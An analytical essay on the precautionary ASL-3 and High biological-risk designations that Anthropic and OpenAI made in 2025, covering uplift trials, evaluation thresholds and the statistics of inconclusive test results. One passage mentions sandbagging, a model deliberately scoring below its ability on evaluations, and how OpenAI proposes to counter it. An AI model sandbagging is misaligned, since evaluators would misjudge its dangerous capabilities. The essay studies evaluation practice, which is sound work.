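# Precautionary capability designations: the 2025 biological-risk decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

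## Capability thresholds and the two decisions of 2025

A precautionary capability designation is a decision by an AI company to treat one of its models as dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, even though nobody has established that it is. Anthropic and OpenAI both made such decisions in 2025 over biological weapons. Anthropic did so in May for its model Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did so in July for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web, run code and work through long tasks by itself. Both companies worried that someone with a little scientific training who wanted to cause mass harm might get help from the model that they would otherwise lack.

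### Why the companies tied safeguards to abilities

Both decisions followed from policies that the companies had written themselves. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. Anthropic's policy was based on a general scheme introduced by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. Under this scheme, a company names an ability that would make a model seriously more dangerous and the safeguards that such a model would need. It promises to test for the ability and to hold back any model that has it until the safeguards are ready.

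The promise is conditional because safeguards cost money and computing power, and Anthropic acknowledges that its filters for weapons-related requests will sometimes catch legitimate questions. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic argues for keeping the strictest measures for the riskiest models and leaving the others more freedom. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI rejects waiting to see whether a biological attack happens. That leaves a model's ability, rather than evidence of real misuse, as the thing to measure when deciding whether to tighten safeguards.

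Governments encouraged the practice. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies committed to setting thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they had mitigated it. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) cite a count by METR in which nine of twelve published company policies contained capability thresholds. They criticize the companies for choosing these thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification, and often with private tests that outsiders cannot check. They tried to derive a common threshold from the number of attacks people would attempt each year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm a successful attack would do. They did not set a number for biology because the evidence was too thin. The biological thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2025 are written descriptions, and much depends on how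 one interprets them.

### The two biological thresholds

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy governed Claude Opus 4. It took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the model came out. Anthropic has since rewritten the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

In that version, Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every model had to meet at least ASL-2, which meant training it to refuse harmful requests and securing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against most opportunistic theft. The ASL-3 Standard required protection against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft by criminals, terrorists and other attackers without the resources of a state. Anthropic had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards, though it expected to need them for models that could help state weapons programmes.

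A model needed ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft once it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic explained in an appendix that the threshold concerns the difference between what would-be attackers with money, up to a year to spend and no specialist expertise could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. In a footnote, it acknowledged that this comparison "is hard to make in practice" and said it was meant to clarify the concept. Anthropic also kept a more specific list of worrying abilities, which it considered too sensitive to publish.

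The wording varies even within the one document. The main table requires that the model help people create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, while the appendix uses *or*, so significant help with a single stage would be enough.

Anthropic based this threshold on help for beginners because such help could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. It linked ASL-4 to the next weapons threshold, which a model would reach if it could raise a team with the skills of newly qualified biology PhDs to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons programme.

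OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated on 15 April 2025, applies the same idea with two levels, High and Critical. A model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it can give "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The help must be counterfactual, so it has to go beyond what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The threshold is tied to severe harm, which the framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI committed to having safeguards ready before releasing a High model. A Critical model would also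 need them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified them.

The baseline years matter because if each new model were compared only with last year's, every release could look insignificant, however much more capable the models became over time. A fixed year prevents that, and Anthropic gives much the same reason, saying it wants to know how much risk the current generation of models creates relative to the world of 2023. But a fixed year makes testing harder, since nobody can give a volunteer in 2025 the internet as it was two or four years earlier. OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT. Chatbots were already on the market in 2023, Anthropic's baseline year, and its policy leaves open whether they count among the "online resources".

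A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI's High threshold leaves it unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The complaint seems fair, and it applies equally to the word "significantly" in Anthropic's threshold. Both wordings could cover a model that lets one beginner in ten thousand succeed as well as a far more dangerous model that lets most of them succeed.

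### What the testers measure

Both thresholds concern *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. Researchers measure it directly with an uplift trial, in which one group has the model and a control group does not. If the control group averaged 20 points out of 100 on a written plan and the group with the model averaged 40, the uplift would be 20 points, or a doubling.

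Because no responsible company asks volunteers to make a weapon, studies give them a *proxy task*, a safer or simpler task that stands in for the dangerous one. In June 2025 OpenAI described plans for studies in which novices would attempt harmless procedures in a real laboratory. The weak point of this method is inferring from the proxy how people would do on the dangerous task. OpenAI admits that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get from biological knowledge to a weapon.

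Laboratory work matters because of *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that is hard to put into words and usually learned by doing. A baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, but a recipe does little to teach that. Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is about how far tacit knowledge protects us, since a chatbot supplies mostly words. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes one way to study this without a laboratory. OpenAI and the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote multiple-choice questions whose answers should be known only to people who had tried a procedure themselves or knew others in the field. These questions test whether a model can state the answer, but not whether a beginner could then act on it.

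Testers also have to account for refusals. A model that refuses to answer a question about a pathogen scores zero on it even if it could have answered perfectly, and a determined attacker might find a way round the refusal or steal the weights. So companies test a *helpful-only model*, a version without the training that makes the public model refuse. Anthropic's policy required tests on models without such safety mechanisms for this reason.

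*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full capabilities, using better prompts, tools or further training. A model may fail a question when it answers from memory but get it right with a search engine and several attempts. Anthropic committed to considering what a realistic attacker could add to the model, including expert prompting and further training. OpenAI goes further and treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. A low score is therefore inconclusive, because someone else might try harder, and so is a high score on a proxy task, though for a different reason: the dangerous task may be harder than the proxy.

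### February to August 2025

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 in February 2025. In the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the document describing the model and its tests, the company said it was confident that the model was sufficiently far from the ASL-3 thresholds. But participants in trials had shown some uplift on proxy tasks, and Anthropic already saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards."

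Anthropic released its next models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, on 22 May. According to the *System Card* (2025) for the pair, the company had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4. It had not determined that the model had passed the weapons threshold for ASL-3, but could not clearly rule this out, so it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". Sonnet 4, whose gains on the weapons-related tests had been more modest, stayed at ASL-2.

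Anthropic said in its announcement that acting early had let its staff develop and refine the protections before anyone needed them. It also said that the designation could be reversed. The company would keep testing and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

On 18 June, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. It wrote that its current models, including the reasoning model o3, remained below that level. It had already built early versions of the safeguards into several of them.

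OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July and treated it as High. The company stated that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, and that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". (The framework's wording concerns help in creating known *threats*, which is arguably a lower bar than severe harm, but OpenAI presented the two as the same threshold.) OpenAI also gave a kind of reason that Anthropic had not. It argued that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, that the new one was a little better, and that small improvements can together carry a model over the threshold. It did not claim to have found where in the series the threshold was crossed.

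Three weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI released GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treated gpt-5-thinking, the system's slower reasoning model, as High and explained the choice in almost the same words OpenAI had used in July.

Anthropic reported that it could not show that its model lacked the ability, while OpenAI reported that it could not show that its model had it. Both statements could be true of a model with a 5% chance of being over the threshold, or of one with a 90% chance. Neither company gave a probability in these statements, so readers cannot tell from them how close either decision was.

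Both companies had run many tests before they wrote these sentences, some with score thresholds set in advance that were meant to indicate safety or danger. Why did both take the same step when the tests settled so little, and would better tests have changed either decision?

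## The rules for models that tests cannot clear

Anthropic's policy required it to determine that a model was "sufficiently below" the capability thresholds before releasing it under ordinary safeguards. If Anthropic could not show this, for example because tests were inconclusive, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". A model could therefore come under the ASL-3 Standard without anyone finding it dangerous.

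The case had four parts. Anthropic had to map the ways people might misuse the model and argue that it had not overlooked a serious one. It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that badly built tests had not caused the low scores. It had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful help from the model. And it had to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next full round of testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the case held up.

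The case for clearing a model failed if any one part had a gap, so a model could go uncleared simply because its testers doubted their own tests. Anthropic warned in a footnote that there might be "a substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction, even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

Running out of time had the same effect. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4, explains that a model's status takes longer to determine as models approach the thresholds, and that the company was still determining the status of Opus 4. Read literally, the policy required the higher standard once Anthropic could not show that the model didn't need it, but the company's announcement said the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". The two descriptions are consistent if Anthropic chose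 the higher standard before it had finished trying to show this, which seems to be roughly what happened. After Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to apply the higher protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it had established that they were needed.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has no equivalent sentence. OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on each new model that the framework covers, and gives each test an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model *may* have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The framework lists three things the group can do:

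- find that the model has crossed the threshold, and recommend safeguards;
- find that it has not, if the automated scores stayed under their indicative thresholds;
- ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside experts.

The framework has no rule for cases where the deeper research is also inconclusive. OpenAI promised to start building safeguards for any model that appeared likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding, but that promise did not require it to use them. The framework neither required nor ruled out OpenAI's decision in July to treat ChatGPT agent as High.

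### Reading a score against two lines

Suppose a model completes *x* percent of the tasks in a test, and the testers calculate an interval from *l* to *u* around that score to allow for chance. The company has set a rule-out line *a* and a higher rule-in line *b*. A company that looks only at the score treats the ability as absent if *x* is below *a* and present if *x* is above *b*. A more careful company treats it as absent only if *u* is below *a*, and present only if *l* is above *b*. Any other result is unresolved.

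Suppose a model scores 45%, with an interval from 35% to 55%, and the rule-out line is 50% and the rule-in line is 80%. The first company clears the model because the score is below 50%, but the second does not because the upper end of the interval is above 50%. Neither company can say that the model has the ability, since even the upper end is far below 80%.

A test with 95 independent questions gives an interval of about ten points either side of the score at the usual 95% confidence level. If a model's true success rate is exactly 50%, comparing *x* with *a* would clear it about half the time, and comparing *u* with *a* about one time in forty. The stricter comparison also fails more models that should pass. If the true rate is 45%, it would clear the model only about one time in six, while the looser comparison would do so about five times in six. Longer tests reduce this problem. With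 500 questions, a model that scored 45% would have an upper end of about 49% and pass under either comparison.

### Why a low score does not show safety

Even a very long test measures only what its testers got the model to do on its tasks. OpenAI treats elicitation as giving a lower bound on a model's ability, so a score under an indicative threshold cannot by itself show that the model is below the capability threshold. Yet under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude exactly that from the automated tests. OpenAI says that it incorporates the uncertainty into its assessments but does not say how. The framework is more definite about *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or using "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would otherwise have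 scored. The second option is close to comparing *u* with *a*.

How much a company learns from a pass depends on how often a dangerous model would also pass. Suppose that, before testing, a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model is dangerous. Its test clears nine in ten safe models, but also four in ten dangerous ones, perhaps because the testers are not very good at prompting. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is still 16%. If the test cleared only one in twenty dangerous models, the chance would fall to about 2%. The company could truthfully report in either case that it had found no danger, but it would have learned much only from the second test. This is why Anthropic's policy required testers to explain a low score as well as report it.

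### Safety margins

A company can allow for ability that its tests missed by adding a margin, *m*, and clearing a model only if *u* + *m* is below *a*. If better elicitation might add ten points, the model tested on 500 questions, with an upper end of 49%, no longer passes, and asking it more questions will not change that. The testers would have to improve their elicitation enough to justify a smaller margin.

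Some of the margin covers improvements made after the test. Anthropic wanted room in case someone modified a model through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, or stole it, and then improved it past a threshold within months. A model that passed also had to stay below the threshold until the next full round of tests. That round came due when a new model had at least four times the effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) of the last one tested, or when six months of improvements in elicitation had built up. If a model had only just passed, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training until the ASL-3 measures were ready.

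An earlier version of Anthropic's policy specified a sixfold buffer. The company dropped it in October 2024 on the grounds that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to determine how large a buffer should be. That reason is reasonable, but dropping the number left the size of the buffer to whoever was making the decision.

Tests can also have a safety margin built in. Anthropic defines its evaluations as early warnings, which should trigger before a model reaches a dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for a later version of Opus 4, uses the section heading "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations". A score below the threshold on such a test suggests that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but a score above it may show only that the model can do something easier. Much of the middle zone between clearly safe and clearly dangerous scores exists because companies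 set their rule-out thresholds well below the dangerous level.

### Two defaults for the middle zone

When a test result is unresolved, the company needs a default. It can release the model under ordinary safeguards unless someone has shown that it is dangerous, as with most consumer goods, or restrict it until someone has shown that it is safe, which is closer to how governments treat new medicines. The outcomes for the hypothetical score of 45% are as follows.

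| How the company reads the score | Result | Default: release unless shown dangerous | Default: restrict unless shown safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares *x* with *a* | 45% is below 50%, so the model clears | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards |
| Compares *u* with *a* | 55% is above 50%, so the result is unresolved | Ordinary safeguards | Stronger safeguards |

The careful reading changes the decision only under the restrictive default. Under the permissive default, a company acts only when a score passes the rule-in line, so the rule-out line has no effect on the decision. The rule-in line doesn't affect the safeguards under the restrictive default, only whether the company calls the designation precautionary or says that the model has the ability.

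Each default allows a different mistake. Under a permissive default, a company releases a dangerous model with weak protections whenever the tests miss the danger, and an attack cannot be undone. Under a restrictive default, a company may put strong protections on a harmless model, so that researchers with legitimate questions get refusals and the company pays for filters and security it did not need. But it can usually loosen those protections when better evidence arrives. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice, but thought it "deeply irresponsible to release this model without comprehensive mitigations". *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, praised OpenAI for designating the model without definitive evidence and offered the decision as an example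 for other developers.

The defaults also give companies different incentives. Under the permissive default, a company that tests carelessly is less likely to find a reason to restrict its product. Under the restrictive default, the company can't make its case for release without careful testing, so it has a reason to pay for better tests. But if no available test can clear any new model, the stronger safeguards become permanent in practice, and outsiders can learn little from a designation about how capable a particular model is.

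Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assesses models from several companies, takes a similar approach. The laboratory also uses two lines: crossing the yellow line calls for stronger mitigations and controlled deployment, and crossing the red line calls for a halt to development, deployment or both. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory was "unable to rule out" that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and it wanted more detailed threat modelling before claiming anything further. The restrictive default helps only if the company applies it before release, so the finding came too late for the open-weight models in the assessment, which anyone could already download.

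A precautionary designation also helps only if the company has the stronger safeguards ready. If they were not, Anthropic's policy allowed interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers or substituting a weaker model in the dangerous subject area. If those failed, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model, or to delete the weights if it could not secure them. It thought it would rarely need to go that far.

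### How far is "sufficiently far"?

Anthropic's rule depends on how sure the company must be before it clears a model, but the policy gives no figure. Its criteria are whether a model is "unlikely" to reach a threshold and whether it is "sufficiently" below one. A company that required 99% confidence and one that required 70% could both use these words honestly, yet they would reach opposite decisions about many models. The threshold is also vague. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

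Vague wording is common across the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve companies' published policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The most relevant criteria here concern *risk tolerance*, the greatest risk a company will accept, which the raters wanted expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on these criteria, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

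With a stated tolerance, a company could work out how sure it needs to be that a model is safe. Without one, outsiders have to guess the tolerance from the company's decisions. The wording also matters in law. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A prosecutor would probably struggle to prove that a model was not "sufficiently" far from a capability threshold.

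The ratings should be read with some caution because they cover what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do, and because the scoring involved subjective judgement. The raters also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so inexperience cannot explain the whole shortfall.

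Anterola and colleagues, whose attempt at a common threshold stopped short of a number for biology, start from harm rather than ability. For each route to an attack, they define the expected yearly harm as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by a successful one. They calculate this with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the differences across all the routes. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are five attempts a year, that a success kills 10,000 people, and that AI raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. Expected deaths rise from 50 a year to 150, so the model adds 100. The result is then multiplied by a factor for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers, lower if only approved users have access, and potentially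 higher if anyone can download the weights.

Anthropic worries that helping beginners would increase the number of people able to attack, which in this formula mostly means a larger N, while tests of skill mostly bear on P. In their worked example, on cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues calculate P by multiplying the chances of completing each stage. Four stages with a 50% chance each give about 6%, and perfect help with one stage only doubles that to 12.5%. A high score on one proxy task may therefore correspond to a small change in risk, or to a large one if the stage it represents was the main obstacle.

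Their evidence was better for cyberattacks, where they could draw on incident data and controlled tests, but even there they describe their parameter values as their own estimates, chosen for illustration. A threshold in expected deaths would also leave the problem of the middle zone unsolved. The estimate would have its own interval, probably a very wide one, and a company would still have to decide whether to compare the middle or the upper end of that interval with the limit. The advantage is that outsiders could see which it had chosen.

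### Why the companies kept room for judgement

Before October 2024, Anthropic's policy relied on tests specified in advance. The company concluded that such tests might miss emerging risks or be too strict for the danger it cared about. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a duty to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. If the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive would decide what it meant.

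OpenAI's reasons are similar. Its framework bases a finding on "holistic judgment", which considers test scores along with factors such as how robust a test's method is. This seems right as far as it goes, because a mechanical rule would give a flawed test as much weight as a good one, even when the company knew about the flaw.

At both companies, people who want to ship a product have a large say in whether the evidence is good enough. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive or someone he designates decides, though the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive is one of the two people who decide whether a model is cleared, and the board and an outside trust receive the reasoning before release. Stelling and colleagues accept that this discretion may be pragmatic while the science is unsettled, but object that it limits what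 outsiders can check before something goes wrong. Discretion can also make a company more cautious than its rules demand, as OpenAI was in July 2025. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could start from numerical thresholds that its testers had set for several of their tests.

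## Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic ran ten biological tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 before releasing them. Seven relate to the ASL-3 weapons threshold, which concerns help for beginners, and three to the ASL-4 threshold, which concerns help for state programmes. Most were rule-out evaluations. Anthropic also uses rule-in evaluations, which set a higher bar and usually need human volunteers, so they are harder to run.

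Anthropic wrote that it had concentrated on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It did not list ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4 as an aim, and had already chosen to launch that model with the stronger safeguards. But it gave both models the same tests, so we can see what Anthropic would have decided from the scores alone.

The testers tried several snapshots of each model, meaning copies saved at different points in training. Some did better in biology and others in cyberattacks or autonomous work, so Anthropic included all their scores in the report to its decision-makers. Where a test allowed it, the testers gave the models search engines and specialist software, and they used helpful-only versions when available. Anthropic's in-house weapons tests covered only biology. It relied on the British and American government AI institutes for chemical weapons, and on the US National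 Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological weapons. It left some biological thresholds and results out of the published document because it considered them too sensitive.

### The planning trial

The test closest to the wording of Anthropic's threshold was an uplift trial in which volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

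The contractors SepalAI and Mercor supplied 8 to 10 people for each group, and participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed, along with its research tools and a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

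The control group averaged 25% ± 13, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11 and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's and reported an uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical failure, a mistake that would stop the plan from working. Anthropic added in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) that people using the Claude 4 models had made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group.

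Anthropic set two thresholds for this trial based on its own threat analysis. An uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and one of 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

The Opus 4 group averaged 63%, close to the 2.8× threshold. With the control group at 25%, reaching that threshold would have required an average of 70%. If the control group had averaged 22.5%, the Opus 4 group's 63% would have met it exactly.

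### How precise was 2.53×?

In its account of the trial, Anthropic does not explain what "± 13" means. It could be the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual participants' scores varied. It could also be a 95% confidence interval for the group's average, or the standard error of that average, which is about half as wide as the confidence interval. How much we can conclude from the trial depends heavily on which of these it is.

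For a ratio of two averages, it is convenient to work with logarithms and assume that the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed. Its standard error is then approximately

SE(ln R) = √[(s₁/m₁)² + (s₂/m₂)²]

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the control group and the group with the model, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of those averages.

If the 13 points are a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the standard error of each average is 13/√9, or 4.3 points. That is 17% of the control group's average and 7% of the Opus 4 group's. The formula then gives a standard error of 0.19 for the logarithm of the ratio. Multiplying by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives a factor of 1.44. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of 2.53 by this factor gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 3.6.

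The table repeats the calculation for each meaning. The last column shows how many people Anthropic would have needed in each group to bring the top of the interval under 2.8×, if the estimate had stayed at 2.53×.

| Meaning of "± 13" | 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8× to 3.6× | about 120 |
| 95% interval for the average | 1.4× to 4.4× | about 270 |
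| Standard error | 0.8× to 7.6× | about 1,050 |

The standard error is hard to believe because it implies that the control group's scores had a standard deviation of 39 points around an average of 25. Most people would have scored almost nothing and about one in four nearly full marks, which doesn't fit a trial in which everyone made a critical mistake. But all three intervals include the 2.8× threshold, so a company that compared the upper end of any of them with that threshold would not have cleared Opus 4.

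If we knew nothing else about the model and treated the interval as a probability distribution, the chance that the true ratio was above 2.8× would be about 29% if the interval shows a standard deviation and 36% if it is a 95% interval. These figures apply to scores on a written plan, and the chance that Opus 4 had passed the ASL-3 threshold itself could be quite different.

So many people are needed because 2.8 is only 11% more than 2.53, and the interval narrows only with the square root of the group's size. Anthropic would have needed specialists to mark between 240 and 540 two-day plans to settle the question for one model. Most of the uncertainty came from the control group, since 13 points is a much larger share of 25 than of 63. But recruiting more people for the control group alone would not have been enough. If the 13 points are a standard deviation, nine people with Opus 4 would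 have left the top of the interval at about 2.9× even if Anthropic had known the control average perfectly.

The trial was large enough to answer easier questions. The Opus 4 group scored 38 points higher than the control group, a gap that chance would very rarely produce under either plausible reading of the ± figures, and 21 points higher than the Sonnet 4 group. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the interval for Sonnet 4's uplift is about 1.2× to 2.5×, which excludes 1× (no uplift). If they are 95% intervals, it runs from just under 1× to 3.0×, so it narrowly includes 1×. Anthropic also warned that the Sonnet 4 group had used an early snapshot that was probably less capable than the final model, though it did not expect further work to change its conclusion.

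### What a mark on a plan stands for

The uplift figures also depended on the marking rubric, a problem that a larger trial would not have fixed. In February 2025 Anthropic ran the trial twice with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%, an uplift of about 2.1× in each group. Deloitte then updated the rubric, and in May Anthropic gave Sonnet 3.7's uplift as 1.53×, more than a quarter lower. The lines stayed at 2.8× and 5×. If the new rubric reduced Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion, the old one would have given about 3.5×, well over the 2.8× rule-out line. This estimate is crude, because the change may not have affected both models equally. But the drop in Sonnet 3.7's figure is about twice the gap between Opus 4's uplift and the rule-out line.

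Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, pointed out that reaching the upper line of 5× would have required a score of 125%, because the control score was 25%. Anthropic had not published the rubric or the range of possible scores, so they could not be sure that the scale stopped at 100%. If it did, no model could have reached more than 4×, and the trial could not have shown that a model had crossed the line.

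Anthropic also gave the upper line as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg suggest that it may mean the gain divided by the score with the model. By that definition, an uplift of 5× is exactly 0.8, so the two versions are equivalent and neither is reachable. A simple difference of 80 points is also unreachable, because it would require a score of 105%. But in February Anthropic had set in advance an average score of 80% in the group with the model as a sign of ASL-3 ability. If "raw uplift" is a loose name for that score, the line was reachable at an uplift of 3.2×.

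The ratios make more sense when applied to the chance of success. If beginners succeed once in 200 attempts on their own, a fivefold increase raises that to once in 40, still far below 100%. Anthropic had worked out the 2.8× and 5× figures for a "real-world" uplift trial and used similar ones for the written trial. It called this conservative because people writing plans do not have to obtain materials, work in a laboratory or persist for months.

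That argument is plausible, but marks on a plan can also understate how much a model helps. Suppose an attack has four steps and a person's mark is also their chance of completing each one. Someone with a mark of 25% would complete all four about 0.4% of the time, and someone with 63% would do so about 16% of the time, or about 40 times as often. Real attacks are not this simple, and the physical obstacles may matter far more than the difficulty of writing a plan. Anthropic said it was not sure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model, which it did not describe.

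### The virology tasks and questions

Anthropic developed two long virology tasks with Deloitte, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the contractor Signature Science. Each task had a design part and a part on laboratory protocols. The models worked on them alone as *agents*, which could use tools and take many steps before submitting a result. A score under 50% was below the rule-out threshold, a score over 80% was above the rule-in threshold for ASL-3, and anything between called for more evaluation.

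Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task, which was over the rule-in line, and 0.720 on the other, which was in the middle zone. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, both in the middle zone. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4's results increased its level of concern, without claiming that they showed ASL-3 ability. It believed that Sonnet 4 remained "below our rule-in threshold". This was true, but Anthropic's policy required it to show that a model was sufficiently below the danger level, and a score under the rule-in line does not show that.

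The scoring method also produced higher scores than single attempts would have. The 0.83 is a "max of 5" and the 0.720 a "pass@5", terms that normally mean the best score from five attempts and the rate of succeeding at least once in five. A model with a one-in-five chance on each independent attempt would succeed at least once 67% of the time. Scoring this way measures the danger fairly if an attacker can recognise the successful attempt, but overstates it if not. Anthropic made this point about its creative biology test, where it reported the average because an attacker could not have checked which answers were right. It gave no reason for scoring the virology tasks differently.

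We also can't compare these scores with February's. Sonnet 3.7 scored 69.7% on a virology task in February, under what Anthropic called the most conservative approach to scoring, and Anthropic cleared the model even though the test could neither rule ASL-3 out nor rule it in. In May, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4 had scored 55% and 63.5% on the two tasks, slightly better than Sonnet 3.7 on both. The tasks or the scoring must have changed, again without a change in the thresholds.

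SecureBio also wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, many with images. In the version Anthropic used, a model has to pick every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, even with internet access, and Anthropic used that average as its threshold. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 all reached it, and Anthropic declared the test saturated.

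Ho and Berg think that was probably a mistake. The best published score at the time was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3, which left plenty of room for better models to stand out. They are right if "saturated" means that a test can no longer distinguish between models. But Anthropic needed a test that could rule out dangerous capabilities in a model, and every recent Claude was already above the threshold. Anthropic could have raised the threshold, but someone would then have had to say how far above expert level a model can score without being dangerous. In February its criterion had been stricter, requiring consistent expert-level performance across all the subfields of virology.

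### Tests that pointed the other way

Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons and, in the summer of 2024, collected answers from novices, people with relevant degrees and experts with relevant PhDs. Human graders compared the models' answers with these. Anthropic set its threshold at matching or beating the experts on 27 questions, and Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each did so on 17. Chance in the choice of questions could move that score to anywhere between about 11 and 23, which is still clearly below the threshold. This was the strongest numerical evidence in Opus 4's favour.

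Anthropic gave the test little weight because it considered the human grading unreliable. It reported Sonnet 3.7's score as 17 in February and 18 in May, but the difference does not matter because the threshold is ten questions away. More importantly, a model that knows less than experts on half of the questions could still be useful to a beginner, who may need help with only a few of them.

The models also took four parts of LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of laboratory biology from the research organisation FutureHouse. A model had to match human experts on all four to reach the threshold. Opus 4 matched them on three but fell well short on the fourth, which tests whether a model can read scientific figures, so it stayed below the threshold. Anthropic had already decided in February that the benchmark was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out ASL-3. That decision was right,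 because a would-be attacker could read the figures without help. The models also had no search engines or biology software during the test, so their scores probably understate what they could do.

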